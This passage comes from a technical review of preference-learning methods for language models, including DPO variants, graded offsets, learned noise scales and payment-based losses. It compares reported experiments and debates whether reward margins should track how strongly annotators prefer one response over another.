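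Its advantage in ranking didn't extend to all kinds of data. On RewardBench, it scored higher than the random version on chat (87.7% to 82.7%), but lower on reasoning (69.8% to 76.4%) and overall (76.7% to 78.9%).

Chittepu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. For a simple linear reward model, they prove an upper bound on how often it will misrank new pairs. The bound grows with

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i 1/m_i^2}$$

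where $m_i$ is the lead that training requires on pair $i$. A pair with a required lead of 0.1 adds 100 times as much to the sum as a pair with a lead of 1, so the bound is looser for iterative sampling, which includes more weak pairs. But the bound is about ranking, so it can't directly explain why the model writes worse responses. Nor does it mean that developers should discard weak pairs. *Small-margin* pairs can still be useful with the right training, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues.

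### How much did the strength labels matter?

One of the tests with noisy labels suggests that some of DPO-PoP's benefit has little to do with knowing which preference is stronger. Chittepu and colleagues flipped PoP labels at random, more often when the two preferences were close in strength, and used a temperature to set the amount of noise. At the highest temperature, 16, the label would be right only 53% of the time for two preferences whose rating gaps differ by 2 points. It would be right only 64% of the time even for a difference of 9 points, the largest possible with ratings from 1 to 10.

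The random version still won 59% of comparisons with plain DPO when the labels were barely better than chance, compared with 56% at the lowest temperature and 62% with clean labels. The iterative version's ranking accuracy rose with the noise, from 80.6% to 84.3%.

The loss itself could produce part of the gain. If the comparisons are nearly random, a typical pair's offset is about as large as its margin, and both grow during training. The pair's gradient weight then stays near 0.5 instead of shrinking as it does in plain DPO, so the model keeps changing until the offsets reach their limit of 10.

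Chittepu and colleagues got the opposite result in another noise test, where they flipped labels at a uniform rate of up to 50%. The random version's win rate fell as they flipped more labels. Flipping 50% removes all information about preference strength, and a temperature of 16 removes nearly all of it, so the two tests should have given similar results at their extremes. Chittepu and colleagues don't explain why the results differ.

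### Smaller datasets

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini read two preferences at a time and said which was stronger. To limit the cost, Chittepu and colleagues used only 5,000 of the UltraFeedback pairs:

| Method | Correlation with rating gap | Pairs ranked correctly | Win rate over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.117 | 62.8% | |
| Offset of 1 for every pair | 0.104 | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Rated offsets | 0.105 | 61.3% | 56.9% |
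| Rated weights | 0.151 | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 0.141 | 63.0% | 62.2% |

Here, rated offsets gave slightly worse tracking and ranking than plain DPO but better responses. Rated weights gave the best tracking and ranking but did not clearly improve the responses. The constant offset lowered the correlation as much as the rated offsets did, so the drop probably came from having an offset at all rather than from the ratings.

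DPO-PoP had an advantage in this test because it trained for longer. With 64 pairs in a batch, one pass over 5,000 pairs is only about 78 updates. DPO-PoP used up to two comparisons per pair, so it could make up to about twice as many updates.

Chittepu and colleagues checked for this advantage on the full dataset by training the other methods for two passes. The win rate fell from 61.3% to 56.1% with rated offsets and rose from 53.7% to 59.5% with rated weights, but neither reached DPO-PoP's 62.4%. They didn't repeat the check on the small dataset, where a run has only 78 updates and extra training is more likely to help.

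An experiment with 7,500 pairs suggests that the amount of training matters a great deal. Rated offsets had a correlation of 0.19 and a win rate of 60%. The table shows how the random version of DPO-PoP changed with the number of comparisons per pair:

| Comparisons per pair | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with rating gap | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Win rate over DPO | 57% | 71% | 77% | 77% | 72% |

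With one comparison per pair, DPO-PoP trained for about as long as the other methods. It tracked preference strength better than rated offsets did, but its win rate was slightly lower. Using four comparisons per pair instead of one raised its win rate by 20 percentage points and left its correlation with preference strength unchanged. Chittepu and colleagues report a 17-point lead over rated offsets, but they compare DPO-PoP at its best setting with a method that had a quarter as much training.

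No person rated a response or compared two preferences in any of these experiments. PoP labels may be easier for people to give than grades, but that is still an untested hypothesis.

### Adding a noise scale to graded offsets

Khorasani and colleagues did use human grades. They combined graded offsets with the noise scale $q$ from their model of annotators, which is higher for prompts where judgements are less reliable. The offset $\Delta$ is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the grade, and they tried it in two places:

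$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{q} - \Delta\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m - \Delta}{q}\right)$$

The first form, advantage-only, divides only the margin by the noise scale. The second, whole-residual, subtracts the offset from the margin and then divides the result by the noise scale. The table shows the effect of each form on a pair with a grade of 2. The pull is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin, including the effect of $q$.

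| | $q$ = 0.5 | $q$ = 1 | $q$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin that cancels the offset, advantage-only | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Margin that cancels the offset, whole-residual | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pull at a margin of 2, advantage-only | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Pull at a margin of 2, whole-residual | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The whole-residual form suits annotators who use the same cutpoints between grades on every prompt, while the advantage-only form suits those whose cutpoints rise with the noise.

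To estimate the noise scale, Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five groups, trained five pilot models on four groups each, and recorded each pilot's margins on the group it hadn't seen. They then trained a small network to predict $q$ from features of the prompt, limiting its values to between 0.5 and 2. This training tends to raise $q$ where the pilots' margins fell short of the offsets and lower it where they exceeded them. The network stays fixed while the final model trains, so in the whole-residual form, the final model generally gets a weaker push on prompts where the pilots fell short.

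The fitted scale can't separate unsure annotators from hard tasks or poor pilots. In an earlier version, Khorasani and colleagues trained the network to predict how widely annotators' grades spread. Its predictions barely correlated with the actual spread on unseen prompts (0.015). Yet with that scale, a 1-billion-parameter model won 54.4% of comparisons against plain DPO, versus 50.6% for graded offsets without a scale. The intervals around these figures overlap, but a scale can apparently help without measuring annotators' uncertainty.

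The full method also normalizes for length. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the fitted scale can differ between prompts just because response lengths vary more for some prompts than for others. They therefore divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response and multiply by 18.2, which is beta (0.05) times the typical response length (364.5 tokens). Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 then adds 0.18 to the reward, regardless of the response's length.

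### Results on human grades

Khorasani and colleagues trained two Llama models on HelpSteer3 for 150 updates, which covers about half of its 36,299 pairs. A Skywork reward model compared each method's responses with those of plain DPO on 800 unseen prompts, counting ties as half a win:

| Method | Uses human grades | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded offsets of 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% |
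| ODPO | Yes | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| MMPO | Yes | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| SimPO | No | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| γ-PO | No | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| β-DPO | No | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| Advantage-only | Yes | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual | Yes | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Full method without the learned scale | Yes | | 56.6% |
| Full method | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Most of the 95% intervals extend about 3.5 points either way. The full method was clearly better than plain DPO with both models, and its responses weren't longer than DPO's on average. It won 70.1% of comparisons with the original 8B model, while DPO won 59.4%, so its lead over DPO isn't due to DPO making the model worse.

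The full method also did better than DPO and SimPO with a different judge, GPT-4.1. On AlpacaEval, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo's answers was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO.

### What did the grades contribute?

The simplest test of the grades is to add offsets of 1, 2 and 3 to DPO and change nothing else. This made almost no difference to the 1B model. It raised the 8B model's win rate to 54.8%, but that model scored 15.7% on AlpacaEval, slightly below plain DPO. Khorasani and colleagues' version of ODPO uses the same loss with offsets of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25, and its similar results also suggest that the benefit is small.

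Much of the full method's lead comes from the learned scale. Removing it lowered the win rate against DPO from 65.3% to 56.6%, and the full method won 57.7% of direct comparisons with the version without the scale. The scale and length normalization seem to work best together. Without normalization, the 8B model with a learned scale won 55.8%, only a point more than graded offsets alone. But that run used a scale from the 1B pilots, so the comparison isn't exact.

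Khorasani and colleagues did not train the full method with its offsets set to zero or to a constant, which would have isolated the effect of the grades. The closest comparison is with SimPO, which normalizes for length and uses the same offset for every pair. SimPO had a win rate of 58.9%, while length-normalized DPO with graded offsets but no learned scale had 56.6%. This gives no sign that the grades help, but it doesn't show that they are useless, because SimPO also drops the reference model.

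SimPO nearly matched the full method on the smaller HelpSteer2 dataset too. With the 1B model and 224 prompts, SimPO had a win rate of 63.0%, compared with 64.7% for the full method and 52.2% for graded offsets alone. Khorasani and colleagues also changed the size of the offsets in the whole-residual version, which won 60.3% at the usual size. Halving the offsets lowered the win rate to 54.5%, and increasing them by half lowered it to 54.2%. With so few prompts, each win rate has an interval of about 6 points either way.

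The intervals understate the uncertainty because they reflect only the choice of test prompts. Each main result comes from a single training run, and a different random seed might have given a different result. MMPO's result gives a rough idea of how much runs might vary. Its soft labels for the three grades were 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999, so it should behave much like plain DPO in such a short run, yet its win rate with the 8B model was only 45.8%, and the interval excludes 50%. But when Khorasani and colleagues repeated three earlier versions of the noise scale with a second seed, the win rates were within a point of each other.

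The competing methods may also have had poor settings. Khorasani and colleagues tuned them on the 1B model and didn't fully retune them for the 8B one. β-DPO's 8B result looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. Its win rate was only 8.7%, compared with 57.6% for β-DPO on HelpSteer2, and its responses were more than twice as long as DPO's.

The full method also uses more than eight times as many training updates as DPO, because the five 8B pilots took 1,133 updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model. Other versions of the method can reuse the pilots, and the finished model runs without them.

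### What human judges preferred

Models judged the responses in both studies and in *MixDPO* (2026), which replaces DPO's single beta with a learned distribution of values. *MixDPO* measures quality by having GPT-4-Turbo compare responses with those of a model given only supervised fine-tuning. It also measures the gap in log-probability between the preferred and dispreferred responses in human-labelled pairs, but a wide average gap doesn't show that the gaps are larger where preferences are stronger. In Khorasani and colleagues' tests on HelpSteer3, the MixDPO method did about as well as plain DPO, with win rates of 49.4% for the 1B model and 48.1% for the 8B model.

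*MaPPO* (2025) adds prior estimates of each response's reward to DPO and tests the method with human raters. Five raters compared each pair of responses, and a method won a prompt if at least three preferred its response. MaPPO won 59.4% of prompts against plain DPO (95% interval ±3 points). The stated standard error implies about 1,000 prompts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with MaPPO won only 52.9%, so a language-model judge may understate a difference that people notice. The result supports using estimates of each response's quality, but those estimates don't come from annotators' reports of how strongly they prefer one response to the other.

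## Is a margin that tracks strength the right aim?

People who want margins to track strength may mean any of three things. The most modest claim is that strength should influence training, so that a dangerous error counts for more than a clumsy phrase. A more demanding claim is that margins should rise with strength, so that pairs marked "much better" get wider margins than pairs marked "slightly better". The most demanding is that margins should equal strength on some scale, so that a difference twice as large gets a margin twice as wide.

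An argument for the modest claim doesn't establish the others. For example, a developer could multiply the IPO loss on each pair by that pair's grade. Strong preferences would then carry more weight when two pairs pull the model in opposite directions, but every pair would still have a target margin of 0.5.

### Trade-offs that wins and losses can't settle

If two models are each better on different prompts, a developer can't choose between them just by knowing which answer is better on each prompt. Suppose the developer compares both models with a baseline on ten prompts and can put a value on every change:

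| | Eight everyday prompts | Recipe | Drug dose | Wins | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | +8 | −1 | +1 | 9 of 10 | +8 |
| Model Q | +8 | +1 | −100 | 9 of 10 | −91 |

Both models beat the baseline nine times out of ten. They also tie head to head, because P gives the better drug dose, Q gives the better recipe, and they are equally good on the rest. Q is dangerous, but this is visible only in the sizes of the differences.

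Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always find the best model from the direction of preferences alone, however many comparisons it has. In their proof, two developers agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, so one would choose model P and the other model Q. Their comparison data are identical, so any method gives both developers the same model, which is wrong for at least one of them. The theorem is about a single developer's preferences, so it doesn't depend on annotators disagreeing.

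The case for tracking strength depends on a trade-off. If the model could learn to give both the better dose and the better recipe, it would be enough to know which response people prefer in each pair. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs by tracking 100 validation pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs had a higher loss at the end than at the start. Wrong labels or overfitting could explain some of those increases, so the 27% doesn't measure how many trade-offs were unavoidable.

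Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much value a method can lose this way. They treat a pretrained model as a set of strategies for answering questions. Further training only changes which strategy the model uses for which question, and the model can't tell questions apart well enough to choose perfectly. One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has three questions that the model can't distinguish, so it must use one strategy for all of them:

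| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is the best choice overall, although it doesn't give the best answer to any question. A beats it on two questions out of three, so standard RLHF picks A. If C were worth only 0.1 on each question, the result of every comparison would stay the same, but A would be the right choice.

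Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method, there is a goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The result describes the worst case and doesn't predict how much a typical training run loses.

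They suggest that checking one's own work is a strategy like C, because it makes answers to easy questions longer but corrects some answers to hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they picked two correct answers, one of which included a check of its own steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, chose the more direct answer in a large majority of pairs. But both answers were always correct, so the test left out questions where the answer with checking would have been preferred because only it was correct.

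A little information about strength helps a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that keeps the loss within a constant factor using relatively few direct questions about value, a number that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Annotators could provide such information by flagging especially poor responses. This is a good argument for letting strength influence training, but a developer could use those flags without making margins track strength.

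### What people say they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of preferences directly. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, they asked five annotators the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Unlike grades, amounts of money have equal steps, so $5 is five times as much as $1. One annotator valued getting a list of data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message at 6.34, while another pair, two adequate explanations of "nuclear family", got 0.13. Annotators said that stating an amount took only 6–10% longer than picking a winner.

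No one paid any money, and only one annotator gave a value for each training pair. On a separate set of pairs, annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum trained with the squared loss $(m-w)^2$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin and $w$ is the stated payment. This loss implements the most demanding claim, because it sets each pair's target margin equal to its stated strength. But they still chose the scale, by adjusting the payments to have the same spread as Bradley-Terry rewards. Fisch and colleagues used the same loss with $w$ replaced by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses.

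In a first test, Whitfill and Slocum adjusted a single number that mixed two sets of answers to three prompts, without using a language model. Annotators had said which set they preferred as a whole. Training on payments favoured that set 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. The same people valued the individual answers and judged the sets, so the test mainly shows that summing stated payments matches their overall judgements better than counting wins does. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference.

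They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real payments. The first five rows show how often the implicit reward favoured the preferred response on unseen pairs:

| Measure | DPO | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
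| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This pattern fits the argument, since the model trained on payments ranked more of the important pairs correctly than the DPO model and did worse on style. But both models were close to guessing overall, and the results changed a lot with beta. With beta at 0.01, the payment-trained model ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both fell to 34%. On Arena Hard's 500 prompts, the difference between the models is only about one and a half standard errors.

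The experiment also can't distinguish between the three claims. Whitfill and Slocum didn't try weighting the DPO loss by payment, which would have let strength influence training without setting a target. They didn't try a squared loss with the same target for every pair either, so some of the benefit could come from having any finite target.

### Can choice frequencies replace stated strength?

*ResponseRank* (2025) argues that ordinary comparisons already contain some information about preference strength. People choose more consistently when the difference between responses is large, and a single reward function has to fit many overlapping comparisons, which limits the reward gaps it can assign. If those gaps were arbitrary, RLHF would probably not work as well as it does. Tests by Chittepu and colleagues support a weak version of this argument, because plain DPO's margins correlated at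 0.29 with rating gaps that were not used in its training.

Whitfill and Slocum found that a model trained on payments predicted unseen payments with 56% less squared error than one trained with DPO. But squared error depends on scale as well as order, and only the first model was trained on the scale of the payments. Comparing correlations would have been fairer.

Zhao and colleagues object that nobody can check whether noise in people's choices reflects strength, and that a method would require knowing the exact relationship between the two. In their example, the chance of choosing a response is its value divided by the sum of both values. People then choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0.5 two-thirds of the time, and they choose one worth 0.2 over one worth 0.1 just as often. The frequencies show the ratio of values within a prompt but not which prompt matters more, so the worst-case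 loss remains.

*GOPO* (2026) trains with reinforcement learning on the order of a reward model's scores and ignores their sizes, again because comparisons give little reason to trust those sizes.

Strong preferences make frequencies especially unreliable as a measure. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that tiny changes in a nearly unanimous preference can transform predictions about other pairs. Suppose people prefer A to C 98.01% of the time, and C to B 2% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, A leads C by 3.90 and C trails B by 3.89, so A and B are practically even. If the 98.01% becomes 99.99%, A's lead over C grows to 9.21, and the model predicts that people prefer A to B 99.5% of the time. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

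They also tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using DPO on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of pairs, and they varied how often the second beat the third. The model never saw the first and third compared. Fairly small changes in the data swung it from almost never choosing the first over the third to almost always doing so. Some swings occurred where the theory didn't predict them, so instability in the Bradley-Terry model can't be the only cause.

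Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this instability or weaken very strong preferences. But the instability comes from converting frequencies into log-odds, which rise steeply near unanimity. In the same example, IPO's target margin would rise by only 0.02, and a stated payment needn't change at all. This is a reason not to equate margins with log-odds, but it doesn't rule out margins that rise with strength up to a limit.

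### Should a slightly better answer win almost every time?

An assistant usually gives one answer, so if A is even slightly better than B, the user gains most on average when the assistant always gives A. On this view, weak and strong preferences call for the same behaviour, and a narrow margin is a mistake if it leads the model to give the worse answer often.

The preferences alone are not enough to answer this objection. In the derivation of DPO, the best margin equals the reward gap only because the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Without the penalty, the best model would always give the best answer, so every margin would be infinite. With it, the best model shifts probability furthest where the reward gap is largest. The argument that margins should equal strength therefore depends on whether moving away from the reference model does real harm, as overoptimization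 suggests, and whether beta measures that harm in the same units as strength.

If the penalty is justified, narrow margins on weak preferences usually cost little. The table assumes two possible answers, a beta of 0.1, a reference model that is equally likely to give either, and margins equal to the reward gap:

| Reward gap | Chance of the better answer | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62% | 0.019 |
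| 0.1 | 73% | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.003 |
| 2 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The model often gives the worse answer only when the two answers are almost equally good. In this setting, the average loss never exceeds about 0.28 times beta.

The objection is stronger when the reference model favours the worse answer. In the earlier IPO example, the reference model favoured the rejected response by 8 in log-odds, and a margin of 0.5 reduced that to 3. The model would still give the worse answer 95% of the time, losing 0.48 of a possible 0.5. To get the better answer reliably, the developer would need a wider margin for this pair than for a stronger preference that the reference model already satisfies. A rule that margins must rise with strength would forbid this.

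The objection does not refute the modest claim, because a developer who wants the better answer every time still has to decide which errors to fix first when the model can't fix them all.

### Whose strength does the margin measure?

When annotators have different aims, the gap between two fitted rewards may not match anyone's strength of preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid, but most users have high incomes and would rather see something else.

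Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 units. But if each user votes for what suits them, the information loses 80% of its comparisons, so its Bradley-Terry reward is 1.39 below the alternative's. That difference doesn't match the strength of either group's preference, and it has the opposite sign from the average gain.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often, on average, it beats the others. Their proof assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. This ranking matches the order of average utilities if annotators' individual departures from the average follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove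 that, in general, no method can recover even the order of average utilities from such comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say a pooled fit serves a "mythical user". They measure the loss to real users by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility the trained model provides. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person facing the largest possible difference picks the better response about 150 times for every mistake. Then, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5.

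Making better use of comparisons can also reduce the loss, without graded labels. When people choose very consistently, the worst case for DPO is at least about twice that lower limit, and much worse if the model must stay close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. This method looks for a model that no other permitted model would beat in an average vote.

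Grades would give due weight to the low-income students' larger stake only if one person's "much better" means as much as another's. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) discusses the same problem in peer review, where reviewers may use different parts of a scale for the same opinion. A common response is to keep each reviewer's ranking and discard the scores, but this also discards the strength of each preference.

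Money doesn't solve this, because what people will pay depends on what they have. A wealthy student might offer more to avoid an irrelevant paragraph than a poor student could offer to see it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, which stops one person's large numbers from dominating. But if one group has ten times as much at stake on every question, the division removes that difference too. They avoid the problem by treating the annotators as estimating one developer's preferences, so their theorem doesn't justify adding up the strengths of different people's preferences.

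Grades also give annotators a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can already gain influence under a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If strength determines influence, an annotator can gain more influence by marking every preference "much better". Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer who lets strength influence training may therefore want to limit how much any one label counts.

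### Preserving disagreement

Some researchers want smaller margins on contested pairs so that minority views don't disappear from a model's answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer, and a model that only maximizes reward always gives that answer and never the one the other 49% prefer. The paper replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so that the model gives each answer in proportion to its modelled support.

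As in the earlier 80:20 example, matching the vote satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. That may be acceptable for a story or a restaurant suggestion, but if 10% of annotators preferred a wrong drug dose, matching would make a model give that dose 10% of the time. Matching also tracks agreement rather than strength, so a pair that splits people evenly would get a narrow margin even if everyone felt strongly.

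Developers can also preserve disagreement among annotators without narrow margins. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward functions and weight them to match how annotators split. If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, functions with 70% of the weight score A higher and the rest score B higher, and each margin can be wide. A developer can train a model on each function and show users several answers or let them choose a model. Halpern and colleagues intend this for questions on which people's values differ, and accept that a single standard may suit aims such as safety.

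Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict a range of rewards for each response. The training data mixed judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness without recording which was which. They then used the low end of each range to score responses to prompts meant to trick a chatbot. The best version ranked the harmful response above the safe one 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

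Another option is to give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers two equally large groups, each of which values only its own favourite of two responses. Any model that treats everyone alike gets half the possible value, whatever its margin, while a model that is given each user's group can get all of it. The paper's method was trained on simulated comparisons and tested using people's ratings of four coffees. It reduced the ratio of best to actual utility for the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08. The method used one ungraded comparison per person, but it required information about which groups each user belonged to.

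*MixDPO* instead learns a distribution of betas. In its model, people agree about which response is better but differ in how sharply they respond to the difference, so the loss averages the modelled probability over that distribution. On PRISM, a dataset of judgements from more than 1,500 people on topics that include values and controversies, it raised a Pythia model's win rate from 51.1% with DPO to 59.6% or 62.3%, depending on the shape of the distribution. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, one shape raised the win rate from 69.3% to 71.7%, but the other lowered it to 58.2%.

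*MixDPO* also reports wider average gaps between preferred and rejected responses for different age, education and employment groups. This is useful if DPO had neglected some of those groups, and the least represented education groups did tend to have smaller gaps under DPO. But a wider gap on each group's own labels doesn't show that the model preserves disagreement when groups want different answers to the same question.

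The loss can even work against that aim. Suppose beta is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and 80% of annotators prefer A. To match that vote, the model has to raise A's log-odds over B by about 23, compared with only 14 under DPO with a beta of 0.1, the average of the two. The variable beta therefore moves the model further towards the majority's answer for the same split in the vote. *MixDPO* acknowledges that it represents differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.
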